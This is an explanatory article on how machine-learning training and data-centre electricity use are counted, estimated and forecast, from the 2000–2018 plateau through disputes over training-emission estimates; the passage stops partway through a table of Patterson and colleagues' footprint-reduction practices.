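# How many machine-learning models will be trained, and will their total electricity use rise over the next decade?

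## What is being counted: trained models, computing and electricity

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers, called parameters, that are learned from data rather than written by a programmer. During training, a computer works through a large body of data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the program does its task well, such as translating a sentence or predicting the next word of a text. Training uses electricity, and so does inference, which is the later use of the model to answer requests or carry out tasks. Most of this computing happens in data centres, which are buildings full of servers (the computers that do the work), storage and networking equipment, and cooling and power equipment.

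People are training more models, and larger ones, while each unit of computing takes less electricity than it used to. Whether total electricity use rises or falls depends on which trend is faster. Comparing them first requires defining some terms, because "model", "AI electricity" and even "a gigawatt" can each mean several things.

### What counts as a model

Llama 2 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, clearly counts as one model. Meta set its 70 billion parameters in one training run, a continuous computation that starts from scratch, using about two trillion tokens of data (a token is a word or a piece of one). Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of machine-learning models, records that the run used 1,000 chips for 1,728 hours, or 72 days.

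Fine-tuned models are harder to count. They start from an existing model's parameters and usually need far less computing to train. Meta made Llama 2-Chat this way, by training Llama 2 further on dialogue. Epoch AI gives fine-tuned models their own entries, and 709 of its 3,731 records name a base model. EU law gives less support to treating them as separate models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computing. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall well short of that.

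Some entries involve no training at all. Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models, hosts more than two million. Many of these are re-uploads, conversions to another file format, or versions with the parameters rounded off so that the model fits on a smaller machine (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026, *Hugging Carbon*). Deployed copies also require no further training. A company with a popular model runs the same parameters on many servers at once, and each copy uses electricity for inference.

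Discarded experiments cause the opposite error, because they use training electricity but appear in no catalogue. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs behind released models. The rest went on trial runs, generating artificial training data and other research, including models that were never released. These figures measure spending, and the split of electricity use may differ because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Even so, a count of released models misses most of the computing used to develop them.

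A bigger problem with counting models is that they differ so much in size. Wang and colleagues estimated that training 5,227 Hugging Face models, all those with more than 5,000 downloads, emitted about 60,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, give or take 24,000. By the same method, the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, is 8,176 tonnes, nearly a seventh of that total. That is about 40,000 times the estimate for BioCLIP, an image model for biology, which is 0.2 tonnes.

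Fine-tuned models make up only about 4,000 of the 60,000 tonnes, mostly because the sample contains few of them. Dividing their total by their average of 8 tonnes each gives about 500 models. Wang and colleagues attribute the small share to the scale of training from scratch, but the other models average 12 tonnes each, which is too small a difference to explain most of the gap. The download cut-off will also have removed many minor fine-tunes. Fine-tuning is still likely to be a small part of the total, but this sample is weak evidence for that.

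For these reasons, researchers often count narrower classes of models. Epoch AI labels a model "notable" if it advanced the state of the art, received more than 1,000 citations, had over a million monthly users, cost more than a million dollars to develop or was historically important. A frontier model is one trained with close to the largest amount of computing used so far. Epoch AI's database page defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training computing at the time of release, though its documentation uses the top five.

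### FLOP, watts and watt-hours

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations in it, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP per second, which is easily confused with FLOP, measures a chip's speed.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide describes two ways to work out the total. One is to count operations. In a standard language model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token that passes through, which makes two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. That gives six in all:

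training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For Llama 2 70B, multiplying 6 by 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The other method starts from the hardware. Meta used about 1.72 million chip-hours, on chips that can perform 312 trillion operations a second and achieved perhaps 40% of that in practice, which gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The two results are within 10% of each other, which is about as close as such estimates get. When a developer discloses almost nothing, as with OpenAI's GPT-4, Epoch AI allows for an error of around thirtyfold in either direction.

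Electricity use can be reported as power or energy, which are easily confused. Power is the rate of use at a given moment, in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, in watt-hours. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so drawing one gigawatt for a whole year uses 8.76 TWh.

Companies announce data centres by their power capacity. The International Energy Agency's *Artificial intelligence* overview puts a traditional site at 10 to 25 megawatts and a very large AI site at more than 100. These figures are hard to convert into annual energy use because a site seldom draws all the power it could. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, an average of about 22 GW. They also estimate that data centres typically use around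 50% of their grid connection's capacity, though they note that this is poorly documented. On that assumption, the connections had a total capacity of about 44 GW. Multiplying that capacity by the 8,760 hours in a year would give about 385 TWh, twice the electricity that the data centres used.

Epoch AI estimates that the hardware used to train Llama 2 70B drew just under 0.8 megawatts. Over 1,728 hours, that is about 1.4 million kilowatt-hours, or 0.0014 TWh. All the world's data centres used roughly 350,000 times as much in 2025, 485 TWh, according to the IEA's April 2026 update *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

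Some of the electricity never reaches a computer. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment, so a PUE of 1.5 means that cooling, conversion losses and other overhead add 50% to the equipment's own use. The Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports a survey average of 1.52 across the industry, or 1.36 when larger sites get more weight. AI sites have a lower PUE, which Smith and colleagues' model puts at 1.145 in the United States in 2024, compared with 1.45 for all US data centres. Since PUE cannot go below 1, removing all the overhead would save such an AI site only about 13% of its electricity. Any larger saving has to come from the chips or the computation.

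### The accounting identity

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, give the basic formula for a single run:

electricity = hours × number of processors × average power per processor × PUE

Hours multiplied by processors gives chip-hours, and chip-hours are simply the FLOP in the run divided by the FLOP that one chip gets through in an hour. Wang and colleagues make this substitution. Adding up all the runs in a year then gives:

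training electricity = number of runs × average FLOP per run ÷ FLOP per unit of electricity × PUE

This equation is true by definition if "FLOP per unit of electricity" means all the FLOP divided by all the electricity the computing equipment drew, and PUE is also an overall ratio. For Llama 2 70B, working backwards gives one run, about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 6.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per kilowatt-hour and a PUE near 1.09.

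Suppose the number of runs doubles, the average run triples in size, and efficiency rises fivefold with PUE unchanged. Training electricity then rises by 20% (2 × 3 ÷ 5 = 1.2). If efficiency rises eightfold instead, training electricity falls by 25% (2 × 3 ÷ 8 = 0.75). The number of models doubles in both cases, so we can't tell from that number alone whether electricity use will rise or fall.

Different sources measure these terms differently. Epoch AI multiplies the power of the chips by 1.82 to allow for the rest of the server, while Wang and colleagues' formula has no such factor, so two careful estimates for the same run can differ almost twofold even when they use the same facts. The terms also affect one another. In Wang and colleagues' data, a run with ten times the FLOP had only about seven times the emissions, even after they allowed for chip type and the local grid.

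Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given quality, but they don't change how many FLOP the hardware performs per kilowatt-hour. Patterson and colleagues estimate that choosing an efficient model design reduces the computation needed by a factor of five to ten. A developer can use that saving to cut electricity use, or to train a more capable model in a run as large as before.

Training is also only one part of what a data centre does:

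data-centre electricity = (training + inference + ordinary computing) × PUE

The terms in the brackets are electricity at the equipment, and ordinary computing means everything that isn't AI, such as email, payments and company databases. Electricity for inference is harder to calculate from FLOP than electricity for training, because a company needs enough servers for the busiest hour of the day, and they are idle for much of the rest. Smith and colleagues assume that training servers run at 80% of their computing capacity on average and that inference servers will reach only 20% by 2030. They also assume that an idle AI server draws about a fifth of its maximum power. The electricity for inference therefore depends on how many servers are kept available as well as on how much people use them.

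### Four totals

Electricity for training is the smallest of the four totals that people often confuse. Nobody publishes measurements of training's share, so Smith and colleagues assume, on the advice of a market-research firm, that training used about 35% of the power of US AI servers in 2024.

The electricity used by all AI includes inference as well as training. No one measures this total directly either, so forecasters use proxies. Gartner (2026), a business research company, counts "AI-optimized servers" and expects them to use 31% of data-centre electricity in 2026. The IEA's April update counts AI-focused data centres, whose electricity use the IEA says grew by 50% in 2025. The two figures are not interchangeable, because Gartner counts only servers of one type, while the IEA counts whole data centres, which can also contain ordinary servers.

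The electricity used by all data centres includes ordinary computing as well. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* attributes around 60% of the electricity used in modern data centres to servers of every kind. Cooling takes from 7% at efficient hyperscale sites (the very large ones that companies such as Google and Amazon run) to over 30% at poorly run company sites. Multiplying Gartner's 31% by Smith and colleagues' 35% suggests that training uses roughly a tenth of all data-centre electricity, though this is only a guess at the scale because the figures cover different years and countries. If it is about right, the 25% fall in the example above would reduce the data-centre total by only 2.5%, and 3% growth in everything else would offset it.

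Carbon emissions are electricity use multiplied by the carbon intensity of the supply, which is the emissions per unit of electricity. The average data centre's supply emitted 0.429 tonnes per megawatt-hour in 2020, while Patterson and colleagues give 0.088 for a Google site in Oklahoma. Moving a training run from the average data centre to the Oklahoma site would cut its emissions by about four-fifths but, with the same equipment and PUE, would save no electricity. A prediction that emissions will fall can therefore be correct even if electricity use rises. Most emissions figures also cover only the running of the equipment and leave out its manufacture.

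The question here is whether the third total, the yearly electricity use of the world's data centres, will be higher around 2036 than it is now. This total excludes phones and laptops, but for phones, at least, the omission makes little difference. Patterson and colleagues estimated that charging all the world's mobile phones used about 7.9 TWh in 2021, and that machine learning accounted for no more than 0.4 TWh of that.

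Estimates of current electricity use differ. The IEA's figure for 2025 is 485 TWh and Gartner's is 447 TWh, about 8% less, so a difference of a few per cent between now and 2036 would be too small to show whether use had risen or fallen. The comparison also covers only two points in time, so electricity use could climb steeply until 2030, fall for six years and still be higher than it is today.

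## 2000–2018: data-centre electricity doubled, then levelled off

The world's data centres used about 71 TWh of electricity in 2000 and 153 TWh in 2005. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher at Stanford University, first published these estimates in 2007 and 2008, and put US data-centre use at 28 TWh in 2000 and 56 TWh in 2005. Koomey (2011), in *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010*, attributes most of the increase to volume servers, which are cheap, ordinary machines. Their number worldwide rose from 12 million to 26 million between 2000 and 2005. Average electricity use per server also rose, by about 4% a year.

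Growth in data-centre electricity use slowed after 2005, and the total hardly changed between 2010 and 2018, although data centres were doing several times as much work. If the earlier trend had continued, the total would have doubled again by 2010 and once more by 2015.

### The 2007 forecast for the United States

The US Congress asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to study the growth, and Brown, Masanet and colleagues (2007) reported the agency's findings in *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency*. They counted the servers, disk drives and network ports in US data centres, multiplied each count by the electricity one device uses, and doubled the result because they assumed a PUE of 2.0. They estimated that US data centres used 61 TWh in 2006, or 1.5% of US electricity.

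Their two baselines for 2011 were 124.5 TWh if the trends of 2000 to 2006 continued, and 107.4 TWh if the efficiency improvements already under way continued too. They estimated that the total would fall to about 47 TWh, less than in 2006, if data centres widely adopted the best practices of the day.

US data centres probably used between 67 and 70 TWh in 2011. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2016), in an earlier report from the series that supplied the 2024 US figure above, estimate that they used 70 TWh in 2014, only about 4% more than in 2010. The two baselines were therefore more than 50% and about 80% too high.

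Koomey found that data centres had mostly just installed fewer servers than expected, rather than taken the EPA's advice. In 2007 the market-research firm IDC forecast that the United States would have 15.4 million volume servers by 2010, but the actual number was about 11.5 million.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the recession. Koomey attributes the shortfall to the 2008 financial crisis, virtualisation (software that lets one physical server do the work of several) and the industry's efforts to save energy, but he doesn't estimate how much each contributed. Datamation's *Data Centers Use Less Power Than Expected* (2011) reprints a comment from the time that the fall was "mostly because of the recession".

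Koomey's scenarios give a rough upper limit on how much the recession reduced electricity use. With the server numbers that IDC forecast in 2007, and with electricity per server still rising as before, US data centres would have used 108 TWh in 2010. With the later server numbers and a slightly better PUE, the figure is 86 TWh. If electricity per server also stopped rising, and PUE improved a little more, it is 67 TWh, which is close to the 2016 estimate. Fewer servers therefore account for about 22 of the 41 TWh between the first and last figures. Even if the recession had caused the whole shortfall in servers, that would explain only a little over half of the gap.

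The recession can't have caused the whole shortfall, because Koomey found that virtualisation had already begun to slow the growth in server numbers by early 2007. The recession may have had an indirect effect, since companies short of money had more reason to cut their energy bills. But growth in US server shipments kept slowing after the recession ended. Shipments grew by 15% a year from 2000 to 2005, by 5% a year over the next five years, which included the slump of 2009, and by only 3% a year after 2010.

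### The plateau

Shehabi and colleagues, half of them at the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, used a more detailed version of the 2007 method. They took the number of servers in use mainly from IDC. For storage and network equipment, they started from IDC's sales records and assumed a working life of about 4.4 years, their average for servers. They divided the servers among eleven kinds of site, from closets to hyperscale data centres, and gave each size of site its own PUE. They estimated that US data-centre electricity use rose by nearly 90% from 2000 to 2005, by 24% from 2005 to 2010 and by about 4% from 2010 to 2014. They expected it to rise another 4% by 2020, to 73 TWh.

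They also calculated what would have happened if data centres had stopped improving their operations in 2010. In this scenario, chips still get faster and disks still hold more, but servers stay as idle as they were in 2010, and idle servers, disk drives, network ports and cooling use as much power as they did then. US data centres would have used 60% more electricity than they did in 2014, and nearly 200 TWh in 2020, 170% more than the projected 73 TWh. The improvements save 620 TWh over the decade, but only about 100 TWh of that falls in the years up to 2014, and the rest is a projection.

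*Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, *Science*, 2020) is a similar analysis for the whole world. It estimates that data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of 6%. Koomey, a co-author, summarises the results in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). The table shows how much each quantity had grown.

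| Worldwide | 2018 level as a multiple of 2010 |
|---|---|
| Installed storage capacity | 26 |
| Data-centre internet traffic | 11 |
| Compute instances | 6.5 |
| Physical servers | 1.3 |
| Electricity | 1.06 |

A compute instance is a virtual machine, a program that behaves like a separate server, and several can run on one physical server. The number of instances grew 6.5-fold, an increase of 550%, which most news reports gave as the growth in "computing". But two virtual machines can do very different amounts of work, so this figure doesn't measure how much computing was done. Electricity per instance fell by about 84% over the eight years, or 20% a year.

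Data centres held their electricity use down mainly by getting far more work out of each server. Between 2010 and 2018, the number of servers rose by 30% and average PUE fell by 25%, changes that almost cancel out (1.3 × 0.75 = 0.98). Since total electricity use rose by 6%, the average server, with its share of the storage and network equipment, must have used about 8% more electricity in 2018 than in 2010. But each server hosted five times as many instances.

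### How each saving worked

Virtualisation was so effective because most servers had very little to do. Shehabi and colleagues assume that a typical server in a company's own data centre ran at 10% of its capacity in 2010, and that a server doing nothing at all still drew 59% of its maximum power. The power that a server draws on average is then roughly:

average power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

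A typical volume server drew at most about 330 watts. At 10% utilisation it would draw about 208 watts, so four of them would draw about 830. If a company moved all four workloads onto one server, that server would run at 45% utilisation, including 5% for the software that manages the workloads, and would draw about 256 watts. The company would do the same work with 69% less electricity.

Manufacturers also reduced idle power, which Shehabi and colleagues projected would fall from 59% of maximum power in 2010 to about 41% in 2020. That reduction saves about a quarter of the electricity used by a server at 10% utilisation, but only about a tenth at 50%, because idle power is a smaller share of a busy server's consumption. Virtualisation raises utilisation, so companies gained less from lower idle power as they used virtualisation more widely.

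More efficient processors were a third source of savings. Koomey reports that the energy intensity of servers fell by a factor of four between 2010 and 2018. Little of this came from lower power per machine, since the maximum power of a typical server had stayed about the same since 2007. Instead, a new server did more work with the same electricity, so it could run more virtual machines. The fourfold gain in servers therefore overlaps with the fivefold rise in instances per server. Multiplying them would give a factor of 20, but electricity per instance fell by a factor of only about six.

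The power a hard disk draws depends very little on how much data it holds, so a disk with twice the capacity needs about half the electricity per terabyte. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that the capacity of an average disk grew by about 27% a year, while its power fell from 14 watts in 2006 to 8.6 watts in 2015. Worldwide, storage drives used just over a tenth as much energy per terabyte in 2018 as in 2010. But total capacity grew 26-fold over the same period, so the electricity used for storage must still have risen to more than two and a half times its 2010 level.

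Cooling and other overhead depended heavily on the type of facility. Shehabi and colleagues put the average PUE in 2014 at 2.5 for a server room, 1.7 for a large conventional data centre and 1.2 for a hyperscale site. A small server room often had an oversized or inefficient cooling system and nobody whose job was to improve it. Hyperscale operators designed the whole building around efficient cooling.

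Moving work to a hyperscale site also saved electricity because the servers there were busier. Shehabi and colleagues calculate that one hyperscale server could replace 3.75 servers elsewhere, partly because hyperscale operators needed no dedicated spare machines. Including overhead, 3.75 servers at 10% utilisation in a building with a PUE of 2.0 use about 1,560 watts, while one server at 45% utilisation in a hyperscale site uses about 307 watts, or four-fifths less.

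Much of the world's computing moved from traditional to cloud data centres in the 2010s. According to Linux Adictos (2020), a technology news site that covered the *Science* paper, traditional data centres hosted 79% of compute instances in 2010, while cloud data centres hosted 89% by the time the paper came out. Small sites still used a lot of electricity for the work they did. Berkeley Lab (2016) expected smaller US data centres to account for 60% of the industry's energy use in 2020, and one of its researchers spoke of "millions of them in closets or small rooms".

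### Savings that could happen only once

Several of these savings have a limit. PUE can't go below 1, so a data centre that cuts it from 2.0 to 1.2 has already made four-fifths of the possible improvement. A server can't be more than 100% busy, and a company can move its work out of a server closet only once.

The savings shrink well before utilisation and idle power reach their limits. Merging lightly used servers in a company data centre replaces four machines with one. At hyperscale sites, the best practice that Shehabi and colleagues describe would raise utilisation from just under 50% to 75%, which would replace about three machines with two and save roughly a fifth of the electricity. Idle power also has a practical floor, because getting it below 20 to 25% of maximum power can mean switching off parts of the server, which then takes longer to respond when work arrives.

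Processors and disk density, by contrast, can keep improving with each new generation, but these gains may not keep pace with demand. Between 2010 and 2018, virtualisation, better cooling and the move to large sites added to the savings from better hardware.

The researchers who measured the plateau warned that it might not last. Shehabi and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the main efficiency strategies might reach their limits "in the not too distant future", after which electricity use could start growing in proportion to demand. In 2020 Koomey and colleagues judged that the remaining efficiency gains could keep electricity use roughly flat through one more doubling of computing demand, provided that governments and companies kept pushing for efficiency. Compute instances doubled about every three years between 2010 and 2018. At that rate, the remaining gains would have lasted until about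 2021. Masanet also warned that energy use might rise sharply later in the decade, according to Northwestern University's *Data centers use less energy than you think* (2020).

### Forecasts from internet traffic

The best-known forecast of runaway growth appeared in the middle of the plateau. In *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, Andrae and Edler (2015), who worked in Sweden for the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, estimated the electricity use of devices, networks and data centres up to 2030. In their middle scenario, data centres use 2,967 TWh in 2030, or 7.5% of the world's electricity. Across their scenarios, the share ranges from 3 to 13%, compared with 1% in 2010, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030*.

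Their starting point was internet traffic, which they expected to grow by about 25% a year. The reasoning can be written as:

electricity = traffic × electricity per unit of traffic

Growth of 25% a year for 20 years multiplies traffic by about 87. The middle scenario's total of 2,967 TWh in 2030 is only about 15 times the 194 TWh that Masanet and colleagues give for 2010, which implies that electricity per unit of traffic falls by about 8% a year. If the fall were 20% a year, it would exactly cancel the growth in traffic (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), and data centres would use no more electricity in 2030 than in 2010. Whether electricity use stays flat or rises fifteenfold therefore depends on this annual rate of decline, which is uncertain.

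Traffic grew faster than Andrae and Edler expected, rising 11-fold between 2010 and 2018, or about 35% a year. Electricity use stayed flat because the electricity used per unit of traffic fell by about 25% a year, roughly three times as fast as in their middle scenario. Masanet and colleagues point out that extrapolating from demand for data-centre services leaves out the efficiency gains made over the same period. Traffic is also a poor measure of the work that data centres do, since some tasks, such as streaming a film, move a lot of data but take little computation.

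Andrae replied in a later paper, *New perspectives on internet electricity use in 2030*, that low estimates exaggerate the savings still available and rely on past power use to predict the future despite unprecedented growth in traffic. He also doubted that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards ever more transistors on a chip, could continue "forever". This is a reasonable warning about the 2020s, and close to what Shehabi and colleagues had said. But it doesn't justify the 2015 numbers. Even after the later rise, data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, about a sixth of the middle scenario's figure for 2030.

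Andrae has since lowered his predictions, according to a trade-press interview, Data Center Dynamics' *Episode 3 Anders Andrae Huawei Technologies*. But David Mytton, who researches data-centre energy use, complains in *Extrapolation of data center energy estimates* that the bad old estimates are still in use, with citations reaching 600.

### How far to trust the flat estimates

The estimates that show a plateau also have weaknesses. *Sources of data center energy estimates* (Mytton and Ashtine, 2022) reviewed 258 estimates from 46 publications and checked the 676 sources behind them. Only 31% of the sources were peer-reviewed. Many estimates relied on private data from IDC (43%) or the network-equipment company Cisco (30%), which outsiders can't easily check. Of the sources, 11% had broken web links and 10% were cited too vaguely to find.

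Private sales data can miss servers. IDC's records left out Google's servers because Google built its own. In 2011 Google told Koomey only that its data centres used less than 1% of the electricity used by data centres worldwide, and as far as he knew this was the first time it had disclosed anything specific about its use. IDC also revised its count of the servers in use in 2005 by up to 8%. Koomey also says that in many data centres 10 to 30% of the servers may have been "comatose", meaning switched on but doing nothing useful, and that the official counts probably missed some of them.

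Shehabi and colleagues dealt with part of this problem in 2016 by adding an estimate for servers that large internet companies bought directly from manufacturers. Other numbers in their model are educated guesses. They had no data on the share of US servers in hyperscale sites, so they assumed it rose linearly from zero in 2005 to 40% in 2020. Their utilisation figures also rest on limited evidence, and the 620 TWh saving depends heavily on those figures. Mytton's *How much energy do data centers use?* cites a 2024 Berkeley estimate of about 60 TWh a year for the US from 2014 to 2016, compared with the 70 TWh that the 2016 report gave for 2014. The newer series is still flat in those years but rises from about 2017, before the global study's final year.

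The most serious challenge to the global plateau comes from a model by Ralph Hintemann and Simon Hinterholzer, two German researchers, who estimate that the world's data centres used 350 to 500 TWh in 2021. Mytton regards their group and Masanet's as the only two that produce reliable estimates. The gap between the two groups is hard to explain by supposing that electricity use was always higher than Masanet thought, because published estimates for 2010 are fairly close together, at 189 to 273 TWh in Mytton and Ashtine's review, while those for 2020 range from 196 to 1,200 TWh. If Hintemann and Hinterholzer are right, use probably grew substantially after 2010, and the plateau was only partly real.

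The case for the flat estimates is that they come from counting equipment. Anyone who thinks the total was twice as high has to explain where the extra servers were or why each one used so much more power. Masanet's team also published its spreadsheet, so critics can test different assumptions, and asked for better data collection. The IEA's figure for 2022, which Mytton gives as 240 to 340 TWh, is above Masanet's 205 TWh for 2018 but below the rival range for the year before.

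The estimates for any one year are therefore much less certain than the finding that electricity use grew far more slowly than computing. Hintemann and Hinterholzer's estimates for 2021 range from 1.8 to 2.6 times Masanet's figure for 2010. The number of compute instances had already reached 6.5 times its 2010 level by 2018.

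## 2018–2022: energy per trained model and the prediction of a plateau

While data-centre electricity use hardly changed, the computing used to train the largest machine-learning models grew extremely fast. According to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), it had increased more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, it would have increased only sevenfold.

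Researchers spent the next four years arguing about what this growth meant for electricity use and emissions. Some extrapolated from it and got alarmingly high estimates. A group mostly from Google replied that these estimates were far too high, and in 2022 predicted that emissions from training would level off and then fall.

### How fast the largest runs grew

OpenAI's chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, starts with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and ends with AlphaGo Zero, a system from the Google subsidiary DeepMind that plays the board game Go. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics chips (GPUs), which is about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP if the chips ran at a third of their top speed. Counting the operations in the model gives nearly the same figure, 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A 300,000-fold increase gives about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero.

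Better chips explain only part of the rise. OpenAI attributes it mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs, and over the next two years large-scale results used 10 to 100. Adding chips raises electricity use directly, because twice as many chips running for the same time use twice as much electricity.

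OpenAI picked well-known results that used a lot of computing for their time, so the chart doesn't show typical models. The Transformer, the 2017 design that most later language models build on, needed only about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, roughly a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total.

OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. The largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware, which left plenty of room to spend more. But the trend slowed almost at once. A 2021 forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, estimated that the largest runs had grown by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice the figure for AlphaGo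 Zero. That fits the post's estimate, since OpenAI's numbers could be off by a factor of two or three. Extending the 2018 curve by three years would have overestimated the compute used in the largest runs by a factor of at least 500.

### The architecture search that emitted 3 tonnes, not 284

OpenAI counted operations but not electricity. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated the electricity used to train language models in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (natural language processing). They ran several models on their own GPUs for up to a day each and repeatedly sampled the power the processors drew. They then scaled up the result using the hardware and training times the developers had reported, multiplied it by a PUE of 1.58, and converted electricity to emissions at the US average of about 0.43 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour.

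Most of the estimates were small. Training the larger version of the Transformer took 201 kWh. Training Google's language model BERT took 1,507 kWh and produced roughly the same emissions as one passenger's flight across the United States. The paper became famous for its figure of 656,347 kWh, or 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel.

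That figure was for a neural architecture search, in which a program tries thousands of model designs and keeps the best. Google researchers had run one in 2018 to find an improved Transformer, the Evolved Transformer. The search went through 15,000 candidates, dropped most of them early and took 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues assumed that each step took as long as a step of the larger Transformer, which takes 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight P100 GPUs. At that rate, the search would have taken eight GPUs about 274,000 hours, or 31 years.

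Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the real figure at 7.5 MWh and 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. Their group included everyone who had run the search, so they knew what it had involved.

| What the 2019 estimate assumed | What Google did | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| The larger Transformer at every step | A smaller version | 2.3 times |
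| 32,768 tokens per step | 4,096 tokens per step | 8 times |
| P100 GPUs | Google's own TPU v2 chips | 3.3 times |
| PUE of 1.58 | PUE of 1.10 | 1.4 times |

The two assumptions about the search account for a factor of 18.7, and Google's more efficient equipment for the remaining factor of about five. The local grid made almost no difference, so the electricity estimate was off by about as much as the carbon estimate. Patterson and colleagues called the mistake understandable because the original paper had scattered the necessary details over several subsections.

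Many readers also mistook the search's emissions for those of training one model. Google ran the search once, and training the resulting design takes about 120 chip-hours and emits 2.4 kg, less than a hundred-thousandth of 284 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues estimate that using the new design for one chatbot, Meena, saved 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

But the correction applies only to the search. For ordinary training of the larger Transformer, Patterson and colleagues measured 316 kWh with the same type of chip in an average US data centre, so the 2019 estimate of 201 kWh was about a third too low. Strubell and colleagues had estimated the power at 189 watts per GPU, including its share of the server, but the measured value was 296 watts.

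Strubell and colleagues' other main finding, that developing a model takes far more computation than training it once, also still holds. The logs of one of their own projects, a language-analysis model, showed 4,789 training jobs over six months. These took about 240,000 GPU-hours, while training the model once took 120, or one two-thousandth of the total. Denain and Wu estimate a much larger share, a tenth, for OpenAI's spending in 2024. The gap is plausible because a run that takes a few days can be repeated thousands of times, but no developer can afford to do that with a run that takes a month on thousands of chips, so developers of such large models have to experiment at a smaller scale.

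### The $100 billion image classifier

Strubell and colleagues estimated the energy used to train existing models. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) examined how much computing more accurate models would need. They collected 1,058 papers and compared the models' accuracy with the amount of computing they used.

According to theory, a developer needs at least *k*² times as much data to cut a model's error by a factor of *k*. In the type of model considered, the number of parameters has to grow along with the data, and the computing required depends on the product of the two. The computing therefore grows by a factor of at least *k*⁴, so halving the error takes at least 16 times as much.

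In practice it took far more computing. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, Thompson and colleagues found that computing had risen with about the ninth power of the improvement. At that rate, halving the error takes 2⁹, or 512, times the computing. By 2018, a model called NASNet-A had half AlexNet's error rate but used more than 1,000 times the computing, and only a factor of six of that increase came from better hardware.

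The best ImageNet error rate in 2020 was 11.5%, and past progress suggested it might fall to 5% by 2025. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* that training one model to reach 5% would take 10²⁸ FLOP, cost $100 billion and emit about 10 billion pounds of carbon dioxide, as much as New York City emits in a month. At the average carbon intensity of US electricity, those emissions correspond to roughly 10 TWh, or 5% of the electricity used by all the world's data centres in 2018.

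The $100 billion doesn't follow from the ninth power, though. Going from 11.5% to 5% cuts the error by a factor of 2.3, and 2.3⁹ is about 1,800. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the best model of 2020 cost around a million dollars, so the ninth power gives about $2 billion. In the published projection, computing rises 100,000-fold, which needs an exponent of about 14. They got 14 from a second measure, the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time, but they describe that measure as less precise. The choice between the two measures of past computing changes the projected cost about fiftyfold.

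Even for the first measure alone, the 95% confidence interval for the exponent is 7 to 13.9, which corresponds to a range from 340 to more than 100,000 times as much computing.

A 2022 revision of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* starts from a new best error rate of 9% and estimates that reaching 5% would take 10²⁶ FLOP and cost $1 billion, a hundredth of both figures from two years earlier. The revision still gives more than 2 million GPU-hours for the Evolved Transformer, on the grounds that the search is part of training. This is a fair reason to include the search, but it doesn't justify the figure, which assumes that Google used full-size models. Patterson and colleagues calculated that the search would have taken about 118,000 hours on the same GPUs.

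Thompson and colleagues never expected anyone to train the $100 billion model. They thought researchers would have to find cheaper methods or accept slower progress. They underestimated how much companies would pay. OpenAI, for example, spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Their extrapolation was useless for forecasting the cost of a particular model, but they were right that developers would keep using more computing to improve accuracy.

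### Four ways to cut the footprint

In 2022 Patterson and colleagues argued that estimates like these went wrong by projecting current energy use forward without allowing for better algorithms and hardware. They named four practices that together could make training much cleaner.

| Practice | What a developer does | Claimed saving |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses an efficient design | 5–10 times less computation |
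| Machine | Uses chips built for machine learning | 2–5 times more work per watt |
| Mechanisation | Trains in a cloud data centre rather than on its own premises | 1.4–2 times less energy |
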